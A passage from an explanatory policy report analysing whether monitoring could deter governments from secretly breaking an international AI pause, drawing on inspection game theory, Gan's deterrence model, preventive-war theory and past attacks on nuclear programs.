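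If the gap rises to nine months and stays there, Chinese developers can keep pace mostly through their own work, and a secret lead would be less likely to grow after discovery. If the gap keeps widening, American models and chips accounted for much of their earlier progress in catching up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued in July, before the latest restrictions, that China could close a new gap quickly.

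This test would reveal little about a sudden jump. Pruet and colleagues contrast AI that improves gradually as developers add resources with AI that improves abruptly at some threshold. Years of modest leads are a fair guide to the next one if progress is gradual. But if there is a threshold, that evidence was all gathered before reaching it, and it might be possible to identify a decisive lead only after someone had one.

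### Acting on the expectation

A government has to decide whether to cheat before it can know whether the lead would last or be decisive. In the earlier model, a very patient government would cheat for a decisive lead worth 50 a year even with an 85 percent chance of being caught in time. It would also cheat if it were sure of staying hidden but saw an 85 percent chance that the lead would fade into an even race. A government may therefore cheat even if it thinks the lead will probably fade, and if the lead does fade, the agreement will have collapsed without giving that government a lasting advantage.

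The other side's expectations also matter. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state is less likely to act early if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance. A state that expects to lose permanently may start its own covert program, or even consider an attack, in response to a lead that would have faded.

Expectations also affect how much monitoring the two countries will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests that the United States and China might agree to warn each other of large training runs if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that is ahead and does expect a monopoly has no reason to join, because warning would help its rival catch up. Cheating would then be harder to catch when both governments were most tempted to try it.

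## How much monitoring would deter a secret advance during an AI pause?

Two governments can deter covert programs during an AI pause even if they would catch only about a third of them in time, according to a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. But they need more monitoring as the pause goes on, because growing supplies of compute let a covert program catch up faster, which leaves less time to respond. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months each government would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. That date depends on invented payoffs, though the finding that response time shrinks depends on fewer assumptions.

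### Early detection and timely detection

In the 1960s, arms control led game theorists to study how to use a limited number of inspections (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). Melvin Dresher studied an inspector who can check only some of the periods in which a rival might cheat, and who catches the rival only by choosing the right period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises Dresher's game and shows that the inspector's best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections are left.

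Later models also count the time before detection. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish two aims that both appear in the IAEA's rules. Early detection means finding a violation as soon as possible, while timely detection means finding it before a deadline, after which the inspector has lost.

In a model of early detection by Avenhaus and Morton Canty, a cheater gains more the longer it stays hidden and faces a fixed penalty when the inspector finds it. If the inspector visits once during the year and again at the end, the best time for the first visit is the middle of the year, which gives a cheater at most six months. If cheating gains 1 a month, any penalty above 6 deters it. If the first visit would miss half of all violations, the inspector should come after four months instead. A cheater can then expect eight months undetected on average, so the penalty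 must exceed 8. *Imperfect inspection games over time*, by Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), similarly assumes that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the delay in detection.

A penalty of this kind is little use if the cheater has already won something permanent. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, introduced a deadline, called the critical time. If there are no false alarms, inspectors can deter cheating when:

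```
share of periods inspected  >  1 / [ q × (1 + penalty/gain) ]
```

Here q is the chance that an inspection in the right period finds the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger apply this to night watchmen guarding a museum. If a theft takes 15 minutes, a 12-hour night has 48 periods. To deter a thief who would lose three times as much by being caught as they would gain by escaping, the watchmen need to make 12 rounds at unpredictable times. If each round has only a 50% chance of catching a theft in progress, they need 24.

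Gan's test for an AI pause has the same form, but the deadline gets closer as the pause goes on.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. During the pause, both stop trying to make their AI more capable, but they continue safety research and keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, it eventually reaches the level at which the leader stopped. Gan assumes the follower has a decisive lead once it passes that level, so the time it needs to catch up is also the conversion time.

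The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion slows down as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. In the simplest version of the model, in which the follower's own research keeps a constant speed:

```
months to catch up  =  ln(1 + u) / s
```

Here s is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start.

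Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed. But after six months it still has 31 points to go and is gaining only about 7.5 a month, so it needs 12 months in all to catch up.

Gan calculated how much diffusion is implied by two judgments in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time. In the full model, where research also speeds up as compute grows and AI improves, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. In the simple version, the share would be 94 percent if the original gap were four months and 58 percent if it were eight.

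Heavy diffusion is more plausible for a follower that cheats in secret than for an honest side trying to catch up with a secret model. The leader's existing models would stay in use during a pause, so the follower could keep studying them.

### What chance of detection is enough?

Gan gives each government four possible payoffs. Survival is worth 1 and full control of the future is worth another 4. The two governments split control equally if both pause or both race, so each gets 3 unless there is a catastrophe.

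| Outcome for one government | Chance of no catastrophe | Value if there is none | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and succeeds (T) | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other succeeds (S) | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, so it exposes a covert program within a response window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other side resumes racing and the cheater gets R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

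```
C  ≥  T × e^(−mw)  +  R × (1 − e^(−mw))
```

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the minimum amount of monitoring:

```
m  ≥  ξ/w,    where  ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]
```

ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how tempting cheating is. In the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319, which means that a covert program would stay hidden for about 31 months on average. The chance of exposing it within the window is only 32 percent. That is enough because a cheater has a 68 percent chance of getting 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of getting 1.0, which averages 2.5, the same as complying.

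A successful cheater gains 0.7 compared with complying, and one that gets caught loses 1.5. With these values and q equal to 1, the museum formula gives the same answer, 32 percent.

The other side must also be willing to carry out its threat, as it is in the example, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The agreement may still fail, because if each government expects the other to cheat, both will race no matter how good the monitoring is.

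Monitoring also can't cost a government more than it gains from the pause. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each government 27 times m, where 27 is another invented number. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the shortest workable window, 6.89 months. If a covert program could succeed sooner than that, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost each government more than it gains by pausing.

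### Why the window shrinks

In the example, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. At an elasticity of 0.5, the speed of research at a given level of AI doubles every year. A covert program that starts later can use more chips to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time to a finding needed to deter | Cost to each side | Payoff from pausing after that cost |
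|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and pausing is still worth slightly more after 18 months. After 24 months, both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, when a visible comparison of the two countries' AI would still show the original six-month gap.

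A treaty that guaranteed finding any violation within a year could still find one too late. The follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, but it would need only 8.61 months if it started cheating in month 12 of the pause. Inspectors who found that program after ten months would have met the treaty's deadline, but the follower would already have caught up.

Gan's main example is a 36-month pause, and Plan A's would last five years. A shorter pause could avoid the problem, because the follower can't overtake a waiting leader once the time left before a scheduled restart is shorter than the catch-up time. With Gan's numbers, a pause of up to about 26 months would reach that stage before the window became too short. A covert program could still narrow the gap before the restart.

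### Cheaper monitoring and slower responses

The analysis so far assumes that the leader can restart as soon as it discovers the cheating. A delay in responding shortens the window by the length of the delay. The table shows the last month in which both governments would accept enough monitoring to deter a covert program, for different delays and monitoring costs.

| Cost of monitoring | No response delay | One month | Two months |
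|---|---|---|---|
| Half (13.5) | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gan's baseline (27) | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double (54) | Never | Never | Never |

At the baseline cost, the window shrinks by about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause, so each month of delay shortens the workable pause by about four months. A government that needed six months to respond, as in the earlier timeline, couldn't start the agreement at all. Even at half the cost, it could sustain the agreement for only about nine months.

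Halving the cost shortens the minimum window to 3.45 months. This version of the game then stops at the 31.8 months in the table, because too little of the pause remains for the follower to catch up. Doubling the cost raises the minimum window to almost 14 months, more than the follower needs even at the beginning.

Compute doubling every three months instead of six would shorten the agreement as much as a two-month response delay, making month 10.9 the last workable month. Committing both countries to the same verified safety research could extend the agreement to month 25.5.

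### Rivals that are more alike

If two followers both start six months behind, the one that relies on its own research catches up faster than the one that relies on copying, because its research doesn't slow down as the gap closes and benefits from every new chip.

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch up at the start | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
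| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | Never |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never |

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Whether two similar countries can have an agreement can therefore depend on the cost of monitoring. At half the baseline cost, they could start one, because 4.4 months is longer than the minimum window of 3.45 months.

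If both countries have equally capable AI, the model needs a different condition for winning. A covert program would be ahead from its first day, so if any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter it. Gan instead assumes that a program must make a certain amount of progress to win. If that amount is what a country racing at full speed makes in 12 months, the window is 12 months at the start, 7 after a year and less than 4 after two years, and the agreement works until month 12.4. If six months of such progress is enough, an agreement can't start at the baseline cost.

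The last workable month also depends on how the two sides would split control. If the leader would get 55 percent instead of half, both in a race and under the pause, the follower gains less by cooperating and more by winning outright, so the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 percent it falls to 2.9. If the follower would get the 55 percent instead, it rises to 25.7. Here the weaker side most needs a reason to stay, whereas in Wiseman's example the stronger firm had to get most of the profit.

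### Changing the payoffs

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values chosen for survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, monitoring would need a 50 percent chance of exposing a covert program in time, and the minimum window would rise to 8.9 months. The agreement would then last about 11 months. A government that thinks AI will decide who runs the world might value control at far more than 8.

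The catastrophe risks in the payoffs are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where racing from the start carries an 80 percent risk. With that risk, a race would be worth −0.2 to each side in the game and waiting would be worth at least 0, so a leader that discovered cheating would rather wait than race. The follower would know this, so even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter it from cheating.

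Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. Before then, nobody in the model can deter cheating. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan also tries a milder scenario, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 25 percent risk. The threat to race is then believable from the start, but a pause prevents so little harm that governments won't give up much to protect it. The agreement fails almost immediately at the baseline cost and after about five months at half that cost. Reciprocal restraint therefore works only if racing is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but safe enough that a government would still resume it.

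The benefit of pausing also depends on whether the first country to develop AI better than human scientists in every field can end the danger from the other country's program. If it can, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the simulated risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If both programs run to completion regardless, the pause cuts the risk only from 99 percent to 79 percent.

### Deterrence with a 68 percent success rate

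With the least monitoring that deters cheating, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. This may never matter if both governments have the payoffs in the table. But if one of them secretly values success at 4 instead of 3.2, cheating is worth about 3.05 to it on average, compared with 2.5 for complying, and the other side would find out too late about two times in three.

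Holding the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, each side would lose 5.2 to that monitoring and gain only 1.5 from pausing. Even if both sides put their whole gain into monitoring, they would have a 49 percent chance of exposing a covert program in time.

Nitze applied a much stricter standard to the INF Treaty than Gan's test: cheating had to be detected in time to deny the cheater the benefit. A treaty that just passes Gan's test would fail Nitze's standard about two times in three. Governments that wanted the stronger assurance would need monitoring to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes, even before the window began to shrink.

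### Does overtaking the leader win the contest?

In Gan's simulation, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause passes the frozen frontier after 12 months. If the leader never finds out and pauses for the full 36 months, the follower is ahead for at least two years. But the leader still reaches the last milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, before the follower.

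The leader gets there in month 39.6, less than four months after restarting, because its compute has grown 64-fold during the pause. Once the follower is in front, it has no one to copy, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of AI. So the follower's lead is decisive only if it can do something like disable the leader's research or nuclear forces within those two years.

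If only reaching the last milestone first matters, the follower in this example has little reason to cheat, but the leader might still have one. Gan's main example gives the follower a constant 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader, but growing compute would speed up the leader's covert program too. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for the leader to win, the agreement would last until month 12.4. If the leader had to reach the last milestone, which takes 18 months at full speed from the start, the agreement would last until month 22.8, when the window for catching the leader would fall below 6.89 months.

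### False alarms and future agreements

Gan's model assumes that every finding is true and that everyone believes it. Avenhaus and Krieger show how much harder deterrence can become without that assumption. In one of their examples, a violator gains 19 by succeeding and loses 19 if caught, while an honest party loses 1 from a false alarm. An inspection has a one-in-four chance of producing a false alarm and misses one violation in 16. Under these conditions, 33 inspections are enough to deter cheating over 50 periods, but no number is enough over 120 periods.

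An honest party loses too much to false alarms. It expects to lose 0.25 at each inspection, or 16.75 after 67 of them, which is slightly more than it would expect to lose by cheating at once and having an inspector arrive in time. With fewer inspections, too many periods go unchecked. A long AI pause might have the same problem if more searches produced more false accusations.

Gan also leaves out some things that could make cooperation easier. The model treats each review of the pause as a separate decision, so a government that cheats doesn't risk losing the benefits of later agreements, as it would in the repeated games above. Governments in the model also can't catch a covert program late and still recover, which might be possible if the lead faded.

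### What would stop the clock?

In Gan's model, the window shrinks whenever the frontier stays frozen and the covert program's research capacity keeps growing, whatever the payoffs are. The speed of AI development hardly changes the timing. If reaching the last milestone at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the agreement in the main example would last until month 19.1 instead of 18.9.

A covert program's capacity is less certain to keep growing. Gan assumes that its compute grows as fast as the country's total compute, which makes sense if the government can secretly use its declared data centres or keep diverting a constant share of new chips. But a program with a fixed stock of hidden chips and unchanging methods would need just as long to catch up in the third year as in the first, so the monitoring needed to deter it wouldn't increase.

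Gan's follower closes a six-month gap in 12 months mainly because diffusion lets it copy and because its compute keeps growing. Its own research is about as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. For comparison, the covert program with 500,000 H100e discussed earlier had 0.5 percent of the frontier's research compute and needed 14 years to make one year of frontier progress.

If a treaty stopped all diffusion but the follower's compute kept growing, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 20 months at the start, but the window would still become too short after about 26 months. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing as well, catching up would take about 39 months, longer than the whole pause. But that capacity depends on more than chips, so the window could shrink if the program kept finding more efficient research methods, even if it never obtained another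 chip.

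## Does late discovery make preventive war more likely?

In Gan's model, a government that discovers a covert program can race or wait. A real government could also attack. States start preventive wars because they expect to be weaker later, and discovering a covert AI program could easily create that expectation. The danger is greatest when the discovery comes too late for racing to help but early enough for an attack to work. If the discovery comes even later, the danger falls, because the side that is behind has little chance of winning.

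### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

War is expensive, so two governments that know roughly how a war would end should both prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains two reasons they may fight anyway. Each side may know things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Or the two may agree on the facts but not trust each other to keep a deal.

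Political scientists call the lack of trust a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* from Political Violence at a Glance explains, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

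*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause preventive war. The rising state can concede everything in dispute today, but for later years it can credibly promise only terms that it would still prefer to war once it is stronger. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, these concessions are worth less to the declining state than what it could win by fighting now.

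Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and each values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's. The prize is worth 10 in total. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war and keeping the prize permanently, and the war would cost it 2. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2, or 3, to that state.

To avoid war, the rising state offers the whole of this year's prize. Next year it will be stronger, and it will offer only just enough to stop the other side from fighting then. Let β be the 0.9, p the declining state's chance of victory, K its cost of war and Δ the fall in p by next year. War is better than the offer if:

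```
p/(1−β) − K  >  1 + β × [(p − Δ)/(1−β) − K]

which gives   Δ  >  (1−β) × [1 − p + (1−β)K] / β
```

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.078. If the declining state expects its chance of winning to fall from 50 percent to below about 42 percent within a year, it does better by attacking.

That threshold is low because the rising state will keep everything the two sides save by avoiding war next year. If a war would leave each side 2 worse off, that saving is 4. If they split it equally, the fall would have to exceed 28 percentage points to cause a war. If the declining state got all of it, the threshold would be 48 points, and beyond that no credible offer could prevent a war. A declining state that can count on a fair share of the gains from peace will therefore accept a much larger loss of power without going to war.

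A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't protect them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, very patient states can't keep the peace once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. AI could create such an advantage if, for example, one side had a cyberattack that would work only until the other fixed the flaw it exploits.

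### Early, middle and late discovery

For an honest side that discovers a covert program, an attack makes sense only if it would prevent a further loss of power and has a decent chance of working. Attacking out of anger would not recover the power already lost. The table uses the same prize, discounting and war cost as before, along with invented chances of victory. The cheater is again assumed to demand the most that the honest side would accept without fighting.

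| Discovery | Chance of winning a war now | Chance next year | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 47% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Middle | 44% | 26% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Late | 12% | 8% | −0.8 | 1.0 |

After an early discovery, the honest side is better off waiting. But if the program continues, the honest side will still end up facing the situation in the middle row. Early discovery therefore prevents a war only if someone uses the extra time to stop the program or catch up with it.

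In the middle row, attacking is the better choice because the program is about to make rapid gains and an attack still has a reasonable chance of success. In the last row, the honest side would do better to give up the whole prize than to fight for it, as it would with these numbers whenever its chance of winning is below 20 percent.

A fast peaceful response makes an attack less attractive. If resuming the race would limit the fall in the middle row to 6 points instead of 18, waiting could be worth 2.6, and the honest side would have no reason to attack.

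In the earlier timeline, the response window closed in month 18 and the lead became decisive in month 24. If the other side discovers the program in month 20, racing can no longer prevent a decisive lead, but an air strike that takes effect within four months still could. Discovery is therefore most dangerous after the response window closes and before the lead becomes decisive, or at least before the other side thinks it will.

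A government also learns about the cheater when it discovers the cheating. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that he was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. A government may reach a similar conclusion about a rival that has hidden a program for years, but it might accept an innocent explanation for a program that began last month.

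Even a state that could defend itself may be tempted to attack if staying armed costs too much. Suppose a state has something worth 1 a year but must spend 0.4 a year on arms to protect it. With the same discounting, deterrence leaves it with 6 in total. A war that cost 2 and had a 90 percent chance of removing the threat for good would leave it with 7 on average.

President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter that Powell quotes, he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might then have a duty to start the war at the best moment. He never started one, and the United States kept paying for deterrence for decades. A government in an endless AI race against a rival that has already cheated once might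 think along similar lines.

### What secrecy adds

In the examples so far, both governments know how strong each side is, which is unlikely when one of them has a covert program. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, according to Fearon, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't easily tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it and might have learned Japan's plans. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

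A government with a secret AI model would have the same difficulty. If it keeps quiet, its rival may underestimate it and demand too much, but demonstrating what the model can do gives the rival a chance to prepare a defence and perhaps a reason to strike.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that when a shift in power leads to war, secrecy is often the reason. Most shifts large and rapid enough to be dangerous come from a decision to build weapons. If everyone can see a state building weapons and an attack would be worthwhile, the threat of attack should stop the state from building them. But if a state thinks it can finish in secret, it may try. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on weak evidence, and sometimes they will attack a state that isn't building weapons.

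The middle row of the table shows how weak the evidence of cheating could be and still favor an attack. Suppose the honest side isn't sure whether a covert program exists, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 44 to 26 percent if one does but stay at 44 percent otherwise. On the same assumptions as before, attacking is the better choice once the honest side thinks the program is at least 47 percent likely to exist. A government that attacked at that threshold would attack a country with no covert program slightly more often than a country that had one.

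If the program would instead leave the honest side with almost no chance of winning, the threshold would fall to about 35 percent. Fear of a decisive lead therefore makes a mistaken war more likely, even though the evidence is no better. Debs and Monteiro also concluded that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming.

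Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a similar problem over time, in which one state works on nuclear weapons and another sees its progress imperfectly. The observer can wait while it thinks success is far off, but becomes more likely to attack when it believes success is close. Because its estimate can be wrong, it may wait too long and let the weapon appear, or attack a program that was years from success or had already stopped.

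With AI, both errors would be easy to make. Progress could speed up near the end of a program, and intelligence agencies might know how many chips a rival had hidden without knowing how good its methods were. Inspectors would make a real program harder to hide and give an honest country a way to clear itself.

### What happened after attacks on nuclear programs

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret program to enrich uranium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack had turned a drifting effort into a determined one. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American planners didn't know about most of Iraq's nuclear sites, and inspectors uncovered them only after the war.

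The Osirak attack didn't end Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons, and it moved the work from a large, well-known building to places that foreign governments couldn't find. Defenders of the attack argue that without it, Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and nobody can rule that out.

Israel had more lasting success in Syria. In 2007 it bombed a secret reactor a few months after obtaining good evidence of what the building was. Syria didn't retaliate and apparently never rebuilt it. Israel discovered the reactor late, but it hadn't started operating yet, and the program depended heavily on that one building.

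Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a mistaken preventive war. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and hadn't restarted it. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, after nearly four years away, and by March they had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The Bush administration thought the inspectors might have been fooled, as they had been before 1991. Saddam made this easier to believe by obstructing inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons.

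The 2025 attacks on Iran show how a strike can make later detection harder. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June, striking the main enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and facilities at Isfahan. The attacks did serious damage, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for about ten bombs, by the agency's measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb.

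The conflict continued into 2026, and in March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres have already been targets in a war that grew partly out of a dispute about a nuclear program.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the usual theory of preventive war doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. As the attacks on Iraq and Iran show, a target that survives and keeps its scientists can start again, and the attacker will soon face the same choice again with less information. A strike on a secret data centre could leave the attacker with the same problem. It would destroy chips but not copies of the model kept elsewhere, and the cheater would have little reason to let inspectors look for those copies.

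In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the program was highly autocratic, or when the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged widely. An American government could probably conclude that all three conditions apply to China today. But China has nuclear weapons, so it is outside the group of countries they studied.

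### Threatening sabotage in advance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Delaney summarises the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, so they would use cyberattacks, or even bombs, on its data centres and power supply to stop it. If every government expects this, none should try to develop superintelligence alone.

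*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that the great powers are already approaching this situation but may need to take care to keep it stable. It suggests that governments tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build their AI infrastructure far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on in their data centres. These measures would also make sense under an AI limit because they reduce the chance that a limited attack turns into a general war.

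A government can't sabotage a program it hasn't found. If the other side in the earlier timeline could disable the program within a month, it would have 23 months to respond instead of 18. That would help, but it would still have to find the program in time and know which buildings to attack. The threat of sabotage works best against huge, visible data centres and worst against a small covert program.

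Open threats might even encourage secrecy. A government that expects its rival to sabotage any large AI project has good reason to hide the project, or to spread it across sites that also do ordinary work. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the threat deters a build-up only if the rival can see the build-up.

The effects of sabotage are also temporary. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran then replaced. An attack that slowed a covert AI program by six months would extend the conversion time by the same amount. The cheater would also learn which weakness to fix before the next attack.

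Some American analysts want their government to prepare for attacks now. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the American think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise on how and when Washington could intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches humans at most tasks. The possible measures include sabotage, cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covered the report in early September and quoted a passage suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

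Stokes didn't recommend strikes. He called them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. At an event in September, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that bombing data centres because of how China might use them one day would be "the height of recklessness".

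The need for intelligence may be the hardest part of Stokes's proposal to meet. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. A president might never get a report that China was about to cross the line, only a series of reports that it was somewhat closer. The proposal aims to stop an open competitor as well as a secret one, and it doesn't depend on any treaty. An AI limit would give the two governments a defined line to watch, but it wouldn't make a hidden program easier to see.

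### Can the stronger side promise restraint?

If fear of the future drives preventive war, a rising state could try to reassure its rivals about how it will use its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use an overwhelming AI lead to threaten their survival. They assume that the United States gains this lead openly. A government caught with a secret lead would need to convince other countries of the same thing just after breaking its word to them.

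Ordinary promises would probably be too weak. A president who breaks a public commitment may suffer at home and lose trust abroad, but American voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign rival. Other countries might also be unable to punish a state that had become far more powerful than them. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, because new leaders take office and people may behave differently once they have enormous power.

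Making sacrifices to signal peaceful intent doesn't help much either. A peaceful government would give up a lot to avoid an attack while its lead was growing. But an aggressive government would give up at least as much, because it has more to gain from becoming able to dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore can't tell the two apart by how much each gives up.

Patell and Guest think it would be more promising to make aggression directly harm the aggressor. For example, the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it then attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after someone else attacks, or systems that automatically shut down important military data centres if it strikes first.

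All of these measures have obvious problems. A country that had grown rich through AI might not care about losing the chips. It might also seize them, or build other weapons without the safeguards. Both sides would have a motive to fool any system for determining who attacked first. Patell and Guest describe the measures as speculative and far outside current policy.

Restraint is much easier to demonstrate if the rival was already unsure about the danger. It may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy another state. Suppose it gives each a 60 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then about 22 percent. If a package of modest measures cut the last figure to 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 11 percent. The rival would still be worried, but might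 not be worried enough to start a war.

Late discovery makes this harder, because it removes much of that useful doubt. A government that has just found a large covert program can no longer assume that its rival probably won't get ahead. It also has new evidence about the rival's intentions. If it raised the three figures to 60, 90 and 80 percent, its estimate of the chance of the worst outcome would be 43 percent, about twice what it was before.

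### Why governments might still hold back

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason not to attack. In a version of Powell's model where war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize and the declining state makes the offers, very patient states fight only if the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1−d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and 100 points if it would destroy half, so in the second case no shift in power could justify a war. A full nuclear exchange would destroy more than half of almost anything the two sides could be fighting over.

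A government might hope that a strike on one data centre wouldn't lead to nuclear war, but a small doubt would be enough to change its mind. In the middle row of the earlier table, attacking was worth 0.86 more than waiting. If a nuclear exchange meant a loss of 50 for the attacker, or five times the total value of the prize, a risk of less than 2 percent would cancel that gain. However, Patell and Guest think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if it believed its survival as a sovereign state was at stake.

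Governments have refrained from preventive attacks in the past. When the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, it didn't attack the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear program but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. None of the four treaty violations compared earlier led the other parties to start a preventive war.

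A state that is behind can also hope to catch up. CNAS points out that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Theft is much less dangerous than bombing, and it can work even when the attacker doesn't know where all the copies are. The cheater may see little reason to start a war over the theft because it took the first illegal step.

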